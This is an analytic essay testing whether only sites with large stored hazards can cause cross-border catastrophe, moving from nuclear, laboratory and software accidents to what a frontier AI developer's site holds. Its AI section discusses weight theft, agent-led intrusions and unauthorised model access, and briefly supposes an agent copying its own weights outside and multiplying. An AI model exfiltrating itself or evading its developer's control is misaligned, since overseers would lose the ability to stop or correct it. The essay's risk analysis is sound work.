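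Accounts differ on how tank 14 lost its cooling. Akleyev and colleagues describe a fault in the temperature-control system in September 1957, after which too little water reached the tank. In Mahaffey's version, a cooling pipe broke in 1956, and the engineers turned off the water because digging up the tank to repair it would have taken a lot of work, which left it uncooled for a year. A year would certainly have been long enough to dry out the tank. The few weeks in the first account seem short compared with the Sellafield estimate, but Mayak's waste was only about a year old and gave off more heat, so that account is not impossible.

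From there the two accounts largely agree. The decay heat boiled off the water and left a dry crust of salts, which reached about 330 to 350 °C. The salts included nitrates, which supply oxygen, and acetates, which burn, so the mixture was explosive. It exploded on 29 September. Mahaffey estimates the force at up to 100 tonnes of TNT and reports that the blast threw off the tank's 160-tonne concrete lid.

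The decay heat removed the water that had kept the salts cool and apart, then heated the salts until they reacted. This chemical reaction supplied most of the force that broke open the vault.

As a rule of thumb, the handbook's upper estimate for a detonation in a pool of liquid is that the mass of fine droplets produced equals the mass of the TNT. The Mayak explosion was equivalent to up to 100 tonnes of TNT, and the tank held at most 80 tonnes of waste, so a comparable upper estimate is that all of the waste could have been released as fine particles. The comparison is loose because the waste had already dried.

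Akleyev and colleagues agree with the Norwegian team that the tank held about 740 PBq and that the wind carried away a tenth of it, 74 PBq. The rest fell within five kilometres, mainly as coarse particles. Other papers give 740 PBq as the amount released. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) does so, although it also reports that most of the material settled near the site. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* (Wieser, Vasilenko and colleagues, 2014) states that about 740 PBq went into the atmosphere.

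If almost everything left the tank, 740 PBq can be both the tank's content and the total release. But 74 PBq is the better figure for estimating how far the harm could reach, because most of the rest never entered the cloud. Using 740 PBq as the airborne release would overstate the long-range source term by a factor of ten.

The harm nearby was still serious. Standring and colleagues report that about 10,200 people had to leave the contaminated area and the trail covered 217 settlements with 270,000 inhabitants. Akleyev and colleagues attributed 27 of 1,426 later cancer cases (1.9 percent) among the exposed population to the radiation. In the group with the highest doses, the share was above 17 percent.

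American scientists had good reasons to think such an accident very unlikely. The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev had worked out from published ecological studies that a large release had happened in the Urals. Stratton and colleagues responded to him in *Science* in 1979, calling a steam explosion in a waste tank "most improbable" because engineers could predict the heat exactly and make the cooling highly reliable. They were right about the physics, but *Soviet nuclear disasters* attributes their mistake to the assumption that Soviet managers would install and maintain the cooling that Soviet engineers knew how to design. Stratton and colleagues also considered steam, when the main danger was the dry salts.

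### A core that melted inside its building

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling. The pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped, and the chain reaction stopped within seconds. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water drained through it for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that the system had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply.

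The reactor had been in commercial operation for about three months. By the decay-heat formula, its fuel was still producing roughly 23 megawatts of heat two hours after shutdown, less than 1 percent of full power. That was enough heat to boil the top of the core dry and melt about half of the fuel.

Most of the radioactive material still stayed inside. About 20 tonnes of molten fuel and metal ran to the bottom of the steel reactor vessel, but the vessel held. It stood inside a containment building, a thick concrete shell designed to withstand high pressure. The shell withstood a sharp rise in pressure about ten hours into the accident, when hydrogen from the hot metal burned inside the building.

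The form of the material also helped. Most of the iodine and caesium dissolved in the plentiful water or stuck to surfaces. Xenon does neither, so some of it escaped after contaminated water had reached a neighbouring building. Less than 1 TBq of iodine-131 got out. The build-up formula gives a stock of about 2,500 PBq for a core of that size, so less than one part in two million escaped, compared with more than half at Chernobyl.

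The accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island started with similar amounts of iodine. At Chernobyl, a surge in the chain reaction blew the core open. The building over it was not a containment shell like the one at Three Mile Island, and a fire carried the vapour upwards for days. At Three Mile Island, decay heat damaged the fuel, but nothing broke the containment shell.

Timing also mattered, because the operators got water back into the vessel before the fuel melted through the steel. If they had taken several hours longer, the containment building would have had to withstand molten fuel on its floor. The accident is good evidence that a core can melt without causing a disaster, but weaker evidence that a containment building would always prevent one.

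### One flood and three reactors

The barriers at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan failed partly because they all depended on cooling. On 11 March 2011, a very large earthquake cut the station off from the electricity grid. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and diesel generators started to power their cooling. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami came over the sea wall and flooded the buildings. The water disabled most of the generators, along with the switchboards that would have distributed power from any other source.

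Reactors 1 to 4 lost their normal and emergency power together. The flood also knocked out most of the batteries at reactors 1 and 2, so operators could not read many instruments or work some valves. Reactor 1's core was probably melting by that evening. Pumps driven by the reactors' own steam kept water flowing to reactor 3 for about a day and a half and to reactor 2 for about three days, but then those cores melted too. One air-cooled generator at reactor 6 stood high enough to survive, and it kept reactors 5 and 6 safe.

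Each failure then made others more likely. The hot fuel casings produced hydrogen, which leaked out of the containment vessels and exploded in the upper part of the buildings. The explosion at reactor 1 damaged cables and hoses that workers had just laid for nearby reactors. Hydrogen from reactor 3 flowed through shared pipes into the building of reactor 4, which had no fuel in its core, and exploded there too. Radiation around each damaged reactor slowed work on the others.

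More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Most estimates of the caesium-137 released into the air are between 6 and 20 PBq, which is about 1 to 3 percent of the amount in the three cores and less than a quarter of the Chernobyl release. The containment vessels leaked but still held most of the caesium, and the wind carried much of the rest over the Pacific.

Barriers give much less protection when one event can disable them all. Suppose a plant has three barriers, and each has a one in 100 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But suppose they are all in a basement, and there is a one in 1,000 chance of a flood that disables them all. The chance of losing all three is then slightly more than one in 1,000, about a thousand times higher. A fourth barrier in the same basement would make almost no difference, but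 moving one of the three above flood level would help a great deal.

The same problem affects the leak path factor. An analyst who multiplies the factors of two filters together assumes that both will be working. If the fans for both draw power from one switchboard, or one explosion can tear both open, the true factor may be close to 1. Multiplying the factors anyway is probably the easiest way to get a falsely reassuring answer from the formula.

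It also affects how many reactors or tanks count as material at risk. Fukushima was one accident at one site, but it involved three cores. For a leak in one pipe at Sellafield, the material at risk is the contents of a single tank, but a prolonged loss of the cooling water that all the tanks need could put the whole stock at risk.

### Turning the liquid into glass

More pumps, filters and spare generators reduce the chance of a release but leave the material liquid. Sellafield is also turning the liquid into a solid. According to Sellafield Ltd's *Key Targets 2025/26*, the plant evaporates more of the water from the liquid, analyses what is left and mixes it with molten glass. It pours the mixture into stainless steel containers, where it cools into a block, and then welds the containers shut.

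The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Waste Stream 2D02/C Vitrified High Level Waste* (2023) describes the product as fission-product oxides in borosilicate glass, with about 400 kilograms in each container. The oxides are part of the glass itself and typically make up a quarter or more of its weight.

Turning the liquid into glass doesn't remove any radioactivity. Caesium-137 has the same half-life in glass as in acid, and the process concentrates it. According to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's datasheet for the liquid, 0.85 cubic metres of it become 0.15 cubic metres of glass. At the 2022 concentration, one container 1.3 metres tall would hold nearly 1.8 PBq of caesium-137, and 48 containers would hold as much as escaped from Chernobyl. Each container would give off about 460 watts of heat, the same as the liquid that went into it.

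Solidifying the waste in glass reduces how much of it an accident could put into the air. The glass contains no water to boil off and no mixture of nitrates and acetates that could explode, and it does not splash or spray. Somebody could drop a container and crack the block inside, but most of the pieces would be far too heavy for the wind to carry. Caesium would evaporate from the glass in large amounts only at temperatures close to those of the melting furnace. The containers still need cooling, but air rising past them can do this without pumps, so a power cut matters much less.

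In the five-factor formula, glass leaves the material at risk unchanged but makes the airborne release fraction very small. Step 1 of the three-step argument requires a large stored hazard that one accident can release, and glass meets only the requirement for a large stored hazard. A store full of glass has an enormous inventory but would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe in another country. Comparing sites by inventory alone would miss this.

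Sellafield's stock of liquid high-level waste fell from 1,236 cubic metres in April 2019 to 1,060.5 in April 2022, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority. At that rate the tanks would not be empty until 2040, so Sellafield has to empty them faster to meet its 2036 target. In April 2025 the site held 1,960 cubic metres of high-level waste, counting both liquid and glass. The Authority expects this to shrink to about 1,150 by 2037, partly because glass takes up less room than liquid and partly because some of the waste is going back to overseas customers.

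The last of the liquid may be the hardest to deal with. The 2022 datasheet forecast that about 660 cubic metres would remain in the tanks in 2032, as residues that would stay there until after a final clean-out. The site had not yet confirmed how it would remove them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation inspected the programme in July 2026 and found the process for making the main decisions robust, but it had not finished its wider review of whether the plans are achievable, including the aim of bringing the liquid-waste operations to an interim end state by 2040.

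## Disasters from one site that held no large stock

Chernobyl and Sellafield could threaten other countries only because they held so much radioactive material. Step 1 of the three-step argument generalizes from this that one site can cause a catastrophe abroad only if it holds a large stored hazard. The rule holds for caesium, because a site can't release more than it has, but a single counterexample would disprove it. One would most likely come from laboratories that keep infectious agents or companies whose software runs on other people's computers.

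### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, but its bacteria form tough spores that can kill people who breathe them in. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) traced the outbreak to Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city.

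Local officials told the team that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used a compensation list of the dead, gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews with families. It then mapped where 66 of the patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Of these, 57 had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Several patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military classes in the strip that began on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day and seldom did so again that month. Livestock died in six villages further along this line, up to 50 kilometres away.

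The immediate cause seems to have been a simple maintenance error. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines ran for several hours without one.

Meselson's team estimated the size of the release by working backwards from a pipe workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind, where about 2 percent of the workers fell ill. Experiments on monkeys suggested what dose would make that many people ill, and a model of the plume gave the share of the release that each worker would have inhaled, about two billionths. The team divided the dose by that share to get the size of the release. The dose is the hardest figure to estimate because it depends on how much people vary in susceptibility. If some are much more susceptible than others, about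 nine spores each would have been enough, but if everyone is equally susceptible it could have taken 1,300. *Note Regarding Source Strength* (Meselson 2001) gives a range of 2 to 600 milligrams for the release, depending on the assumptions.

The death toll is also uncertain. Meselson and colleagues documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors. CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, puts the toll at 70 or more. Dhawan and colleagues mention witness accounts of about 105 deaths.

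Less than a gram of spores therefore killed dozens of people at Sverdlovsk, whereas Chernobyl released about 26 kilograms of caesium-137. Sverdlovsk is not a counterexample to step 1, because the harm stayed within 50 kilometres and the estimate covers only the spores that escaped. Compound 19 was a production plant, so its stock may have been large, but nobody outside the Soviet military knew how much it held.

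The spores also behaved much like fallout, drifting downwind and thinning out, and investigators found no sign that patients infected each other. The amount released therefore limited the toll. Under the assumptions behind the lowest and highest dose estimates, ten times as many spores would have raised the illness rate at the workshop from 2 percent to between about 9 and 18 percent.

A longer leak in the Chinese city of Lanzhou in 2019 reached far more people. An animal vaccine factory used expired disinfectant, and *Brucella* bacteria escaped in its waste gas from late July into August. Dhawan and colleagues report that 10,528 of 68,571 people tested had caught the infection by November 2020, with no reported deaths. People mostly catch *Brucella* from animals, unpasteurised milk or contaminated air, so this too was mainly a disaster for people near the plant.

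### The influenza strain that came back

The H1N1 type of influenza stopped circulating in people in 1957, when a new type, H2N2, replaced it. In May 1977 H1N1 reappeared in north-east China, and soon afterwards in the Soviet Union, and then spread around the world. It was generally mild. People under about 20 caught it most often because they had been born too late to have been exposed to it before. *Adaptation of influenza viruses to human airway receptors* describes how it kept circulating alongside the type that was then dominant.

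The strongest evidence that the 1977 reappearance was unusual is genetic. Influenza accumulates mutations at a fairly steady rate, so counting them gives a rough estimate of how long the virus has been evolving. Wertheim (2010), in *The Re-Emergence of H1N1 Influenza Virus in 1977*, compared the number of mutations in many strains with the years they were collected. The strains from 1977 onwards were missing about 27 years of mutations. The simplest explanation is that the virus had been kept in a freezer since about 1950.

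How the virus got out of the freezer is less clear. Dhawan and colleagues treat an accidental release during laboratory work as established. They point out that many samples of the virus were sensitive to temperature, which is typical of strains that researchers weaken for live vaccines. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The reemergent 1977 H1N1 strain and the gain-of-function debate*, also doubt a natural origin but leave open a laboratory accident, an escape from a vaccine trial and a biological weapon. The microbiologist Peter Palese favoured the vaccine trial explanation. ScienceAlert quotes him as writing in 2004 that the trials had exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus, and links this claim to his conversations with China's leading influenza expert.

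*The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* disputes this and calls the origin unknown. Its first argument is that one of the virus's gene segments resembles a strain from 1947, so the virus was a mixture, and mixtures can form in nature. Its second is that the laboratory responsible would have admitted it by now. The second argument is weak, because Soviet authorities maintained the story about contaminated meat for more than a decade. The first is better, but it does not explain how the other segments could have stayed almost unchanged for 27 years.

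The virus therefore probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, but nobody has identified the site. Wertheim estimates that it had been spreading for about a year before anyone noticed it, so the first known cases may have been far from the source.

Another possible case is the 1995 epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, which mosquitoes spread among horses and people. It infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus was identical to one in a local laboratory's test materials, which had earlier turned out to contain live virus. But as Dhawan and colleagues explain, the same strain caused outbreaks again between 2000 and 2003, when few laboratories still used it, so the scientists who had proposed a laboratory escape reconsidered.

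### Why the starting quantity hardly matters

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. If N₀ people catch a virus directly from an accident, then the number of new cases after n rounds of infection ("generations") is

new cases = N₀ × Rⁿ

Suppose that R is 2 and the accident infects one laboratory worker. The worker infects two people, they infect four, and the tenth generation has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 new cases. Adding up all the generations gives 2,047 people. A larger accident gets further in the same time:

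| People infected by the accident | New cases in the tenth generation | Generations until there are a million new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 1,024,000 | 10 |

If each infected person infects two others, an outbreak that starts with a thousand times as many infections is only about ten generations ahead. For influenza, where a generation takes roughly three days, that is about a month. If the 1977 virus did come from a trial on several thousand recruits, its spread was about five weeks ahead of an outbreak starting from a single infected technician.

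Growth slows down once many people have recovered and become immune. In the simplest model of an epidemic that starts with a few cases, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

When R is 2, z is about 80 percent. N₀ does not appear in the equation, so the final size is practically the same whether the accident infected one person or a thousand. Real epidemics are usually smaller because people mix unevenly and change their behaviour when others fall ill.

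The starting quantity matters much more when R is below 1. The total number of cases is then N₀/(1 − R), so ten first cases with an R of 0.5 lead to about 20 in all. Anthrax at Sverdlovsk had an R of practically zero, so the total was the number of people the spores infected directly.

Even when R is 2, the number of initial cases affects whether an outbreak takes hold, because a single infected person may happen to infect nobody. If the number of people each person infects varies purely by chance around an average of two, an outbreak that starts with one case has about a 20 percent chance of dying out. With ten initial cases, the chance is less than one in a million.

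In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus, which infects cattle, sheep and pigs, escaped from a damaged waste pipe at Pirbright in Surrey, England, and caused an outbreak. A vaccine manufacturer there was using 10,000 litres of the strain, while a research institute next door had only tiny amounts. Each blamed the other, and Dhawan and colleagues regard the exact source as unresolved. Either could have started the same outbreak, which shows how little the size of a stock can matter in practice.

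People can also lower R. The authorities culled 1,578 animals, and the Pirbright outbreak ended after infecting 278 animals at eight premises. Dhawan and colleagues cite a reproduction number of about 15 for this outbreak and about 4 for Britain's far more damaging outbreak of 2001, so a high initial R need not lead to a large epidemic. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. The student infected in Singapore passed it to nobody. In Beijing there were 11 cases and one death before quarantining at least 747 people stopped the spread.

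None of these cases is a perfect counterexample to step 1. The 1977 influenza was mild, and its origin is disputed, as is that of the 1995 epidemic. COVID-19 did harm on the necessary scale, but its origin is also unresolved. A World Health Organization advisory group considers spread from animals the best-supported explanation but cannot exclude a laboratory accident. Still, step 1 is a claim about what is possible. SARS did escape from laboratories, and whether an escaped virus spreads depends on R and the response but hardly at all on how much was stored. Step 1 is therefore false if "large" refers to an amount.

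### One faulty update

CrowdStrike is a cybersecurity company whose software watches its customers' computers for attacks. The software runs in the core of Windows, so if it crashes, the whole computer can crash. The company regularly sends the software small files of instructions to keep up with new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that one of these updates went out at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024.

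The main fault was that the update called for a check on 21 values, but the software on the computers supplied only 20 (The Hacker News, 2024). When the software tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. According to Insurance Journal (2024), the failure grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and cut off access to health care and banking. Microsoft said the effects were so broad despite the small percentage because many organisations that run critical services use CrowdStrike. Computers running Linux or macOS kept working because they do not use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

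CrowdStrike's faulty file did damage because millions of computers were set up to accept whatever the company sent, automatically and within minutes. The company's site held nothing hazardous like a reactor core or a vial of virus. A crashed computer could not pass the fault to others, so the fault could reach only computers that already had the company's software installed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Computers that kept crashing were harder to fix, because they couldn't reliably download a correction. Someone had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* notes that this had to be done by hand unless an organisation's technicians could automate it. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024)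 reports that, compared with the week before the update, more than 97 percent of its Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so those that did probably recovered more slowly than the figures suggest.

Most of the harm lasted days, so this was a very large disruption but hardly a catastrophe. A fault that erased disks could have reached the same computers just as quickly and done much more lasting damage, but that is an extrapolation.

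### Three routes from one site

One site can therefore cause harm over a wide area in at least three ways. It can release part of a large stock, let out something that multiplies, or pass a fault through existing connections.

| | Large stock | Multiplication after escape | Existing connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Chernobyl | 1977 influenza | CrowdStrike |
| What limits the harm | The amount released, the weather and who lives downwind | The number of people without immunity, and how far they and the authorities can reduce R | The number of connected systems and what depends on them |
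| How fast it acts | Hours to days to reach other countries, then decades of contamination | Slowly at first, then worldwide within months | Minutes to hours |
| Whether anyone can recall it | No; people can only leave, clean up or wait for it to decay | Only while there are few cases and someone knows about them | The supplier can stop sending it, but each damaged system needs repair |

Some of the limits are also easier to work out beforehand than others. A reactor operator can calculate the core's caesium from its records, and a software supplier can count its installations. A laboratory's records help much less, because they don't include how many people outside are immune or how quickly a government would react.

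The best time to act also differs. Quarantine worked against SARS because doctors noticed the first cases early, while the 1977 virus may have spread for a year before it was detected. Once a faulty software update goes out, there is almost no time to act, so suppliers can send each update to a small share of customers first and wait to see whether anything breaks.

The routes can also combine. In 2005, a supplier mistakenly sent test kits containing H2N2 influenza to laboratories in 18 countries, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*. H2N2 had stopped circulating in 1968, so people born later had never been exposed to it. After these ordinary deliveries, a laboratory accident in any of those countries could have released a virus able to multiply. Health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples, which could work because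 the virus was still in its containers. No known infection followed.

### What it would cost to save the premise

A defender of step 1 can reply that a virus's capacity to multiply is itself a stored hazard, so even one vial is a large hazard. European law on chemical plants gives this reply some support, because it also counts what a runaway process could produce. This is a reasonable use of the word "hazard", and it makes step 1 true of viruses again.

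The drawback is that "inventory" no longer refers to a quantity. Removing 99 percent of the caesium from a tank at Sellafield would cut the worst possible release by 99 percent, but destroying 99 of a laboratory's 100 vials might barely reduce the worst possible epidemic. Someone who knew the site's contents could also no longer calculate an upper limit on the harm.

It is unclear whether this hazard is stored at the site at all. If the 1977 virus did spend 27 years in a freezer, it hardly changed in that time, but it became more dangerous because a generation grew up without immunity to it. CrowdStrike is an even harder case, because counting its hazard as stored would mean treating its connections to millions of computers in airports, banks and hospitals as part of what the company held.

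With both additions, step 1 becomes the claim that a site can cause a catastrophe only if something about it could cause one. Nobody would dispute this, but the conclusion then depends entirely on step 2. A defender could not rely on weights being inert in storage, because a frozen virus is inert too. Step 2 would have to show that nothing at an AI developer's site could multiply after escaping, although weights are easy to copy, and that no failure there could do great damage elsewhere through the site's connections.

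## What a frontier AI developer's site holds

A frontier AI developer's site holds several things that could cause harm elsewhere: stored energy, model weights, computers that can run thousands of agents, records of flaws in other people's software, and training runs still in progress. None of these is like a vat of caesium, and they differ greatly in whether they do harm on their own and whether anyone can stop them or get them back.

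### Electricity, batteries and fuel

A large AI data centre can draw a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a Chernobyl-type reactor generated. The site stores hardly any of that energy. It arrives by cable, turns into heat in the chips and leaves with the cooling air or water. If the power fails, the chips stop producing heat almost at once, whereas reactor fuel keeps producing heat for years.

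The site stores energy in backup batteries and in diesel for the generators. If the batteries can run a one-gigawatt site for five minutes, they hold 10⁹ watts × 300 seconds = 3 × 10¹¹ joules, or about 70 tonnes of TNT. This is not far below the upper estimate for the explosion at Mayak. But batteries burn over hours instead of exploding all at once, and their toxic smoke is dangerous mainly to people nearby. A battery room also has nothing like Mayak's radioactive waste to spread.

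A fire can still affect people far away who depend on the computers. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 public computer systems offline. As in the CrowdStrike outage, the harm spread through existing connections, and good backups would have prevented much of it.

### The weights

The weights of a large model fit on a portable drive. Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral, has 1.05 trillion weights, which take up about a terabyte at one byte each. They do nothing until someone loads them into suitable chips, but one server with eight of the best chips has enough memory to hold them.

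When caesium escapes from a tank, less remains inside, but a thief can copy a model's weights without changing the original, so a developer can lose control of them while its own records show nothing missing. Half of a model's weights are also of little use without expensive repair work, whereas losing half the caesium in a tank does roughly half the damage of losing all of it. A thief with a complete copy of the weights can make more identical copies. Shutting down the developer's data centre would not affect those copies, and the developer would have no way of finding them all.

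The size of the file gives some protection. If the developer limits outbound data from its secure computers to one megabyte a second, copying out a terabyte takes nearly 12 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Without the limit, it takes a little over two hours on an ordinary gigabit connection.

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote a report for RAND, an American research institute, on protecting model weights from theft. The report describes 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It estimated which attackers could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states, and defined five levels of security. A developer at level 3 should be able to keep out organised criminals and dishonest employees, while one at level 5 should withstand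 even the most capable states.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 measures for reaching level 3 and estimates that a developer could introduce them in six to 12 months. For level 5, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special buildings for running finished models. RAND considers them feasible with existing technology and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, so a developer that serves millions of customers and changes its models every few weeks could hardly work that way.

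The leading developers appear to be well short of level 5. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* summarized a *Financial Times* report on security reviews that put both companies at or just below level 3. This account is second-hand, so the exact rating may be inaccurate.

Outsiders broke into both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, but none of the known intrusions reached the weights. Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to hack Anthropic after its human researchers had failed for several days. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the agents took less than 12 hours and got in through flaws in third-party business software. They reached salary data, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic said the agents did not reach its source code or weights. Infobae's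 *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that, in an earlier case, three researchers got from OpenAI's public developer forum to its internal code in under 72 hours, spending less than $3,000 on AI.

Infobae concludes that each developer guards its models closely but runs the rest of its business on the same office software as an ordinary company. As far as outsiders know, no one has broken through the protection around the models so far. But the attackers in these cases were small teams with modest budgets, so the cases are weak evidence of how well that protection would work against a state. A state that succeeded would also have good reason to keep it secret.

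People can get some of a model's value without copying its file. In April 2026, a group of outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model meant only for selected organisations. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* reports that they relied on one member's access as a contractor and guessed the model's online address. Anthropic could cut off this access because the group was sending requests to a model that stayed on computers the company or its suppliers controlled.

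Distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them, is harder to undo. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. Knowledge of how to build models can leave even more easily. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of it. Guarding one file will not block either route, though neither gives a competitor an exact copy.

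### What happens when developers publish weights

Developers have repeatedly and deliberately released all of a model's weights, which nobody would do with the contents of a reactor core. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* notes that most leading Chinese developers publish their best models for anyone to download. In reactor terms, the release fraction is 100 percent. If weights were harmful in the way caesium is, the first such publication would have been a disaster. None has caused one, which is strong evidence that weights do no harm unaided.

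It is weaker evidence that losing the strongest weights would be harmless. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. So each publication tests a level of ability that American developers had already reached and that defenders have had some months to prepare for. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of how well it finds and exploits software flaws, but a thief with the weights could have used the model without the company's permission or safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that, in a May 2026 update on the model, the company said no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

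If openly published models would match a stolen model about half a year later anyway, the theft gives the thief about half a year's lead and costs defenders about half a year of preparation. That loss could matter a lot if defenders needed the time to repair banks' and power companies' software, but it would matter less for a danger that nobody was going to fix in six months. The lag may not stay at six months, particularly if it depends on distillation that American developers learn to block.

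### How many agents the computers can run

The chips that train a model can later run many copies of it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined millions of copies in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, each more able than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at ten or more times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

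This computing capacity is more like a reactor's power output than a stock of caesium. It is the amount of work the site can do in an hour, and unused capacity does not accumulate. Someone who steals the model's weights does not gain this capacity. A thief with one server can run a few copies of the model, but running 30,000 agents takes far more chips.

There are good reasons to think that 30,000 agents usually do the work of far fewer than 30,000 employees, even though agents can work all night. In one future Anthropic has sketched, a company of 100 people does the work of 100,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The 100 people could then do at most a thousandth of the work themselves. If even 1 percent of it still needed a person, the company could do only as much work as 10,000 people, however many agents it had.

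Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If agents can share out a fraction p of a job among N copies, and the rest has to go at its old pace, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

With 30,000 copies and p = 0.9, the factor is just under 10, and doubling the number of copies barely changes it. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Some work also takes a fixed time no matter who does it. Anthropic gives the example of finding out what a drug does to people over decades.

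Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Among thirty thousand people, some would notice an error that the others missed, but agents with identical weights may all miss it. Emergency barriers that share one basement have the same weakness, because one event can disable them all.

These objections apply more to building systems than to breaking into them. A company has to check an agent's code before relying on it. An attacker can let thousands of agents try, ignore the failures and use the one attempt that works, so human review limits the attacker much less. Cathedral's success after its own researchers had given up is a small example. The number of copies may therefore be a better guide to possible harm than to useful output.

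Agents differ from everything else on the site because they can take actions. Whether those actions do harm depends on the agents' instructions, how they act on them and which systems they can reach. Those systems may include another company's, as OpenAI found in July 2026. Switching off the computers stops the agents, with no equivalent of decay heat, but does not undo anything they have already sent, deleted or installed elsewhere. An agent that had copied its own weights to outside computers would be a much worse case, because the copies could keep running and multiply as a virus does, though only on computers with suitable chips.

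### Thousands of unpatched flaws

Agents' output can accumulate even if their capacity to work cannot. Mythos Preview produced something close to a literal stock of software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had used the model to find thousands of flaws, unknown to the software's developers, across every major operating system and web browser. Such a flaw may let an attacker take over a computer or read its data until someone writes a patch to correct it and the computer's owner installs the patch. Anthropic said it was withholding the details because over 99 percent of the flaws had no patch at the time.

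Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their own software. It also searched for flaws in open-source software, whose code is public and which volunteers often maintain. One early find was a flaw, since patched, in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use for secure connections. According to Help Net Security, the model built an attack that could forge a certificate, so that a fake website could pass for a bank's.

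Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source work. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied out some of the May figures, which makes it possible to see how the stock has changed:

| | Late May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
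| Patched after a report | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Over those months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and a little over three a day were patched. Unpatched flaws, like iodine in a reactor, accumulate for as long as production exceeds removal. At three patches a day, the November backlog would take almost four years to clear even if no new reports arrived. Patches always lag behind reports, though, so the patch rate may well improve.

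Another group of flaws is waiting to be reported. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 through that route. That leaves about 4,100, but other people will already have reported some of these, so the number of confirmed but unreported flaws is lower. Anthropic says that there are many and that it lacks the capacity to report them faster, because people have to check each one first.

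The total of 37,966 is much less reliable. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these "candidates" as every distinct crash or suspected flaw the model produced, before anyone checked it. The outside firms' 94 percent success rate covers only the one-sixth of candidates they reviewed. Anthropic directs the firms towards the findings that look most serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

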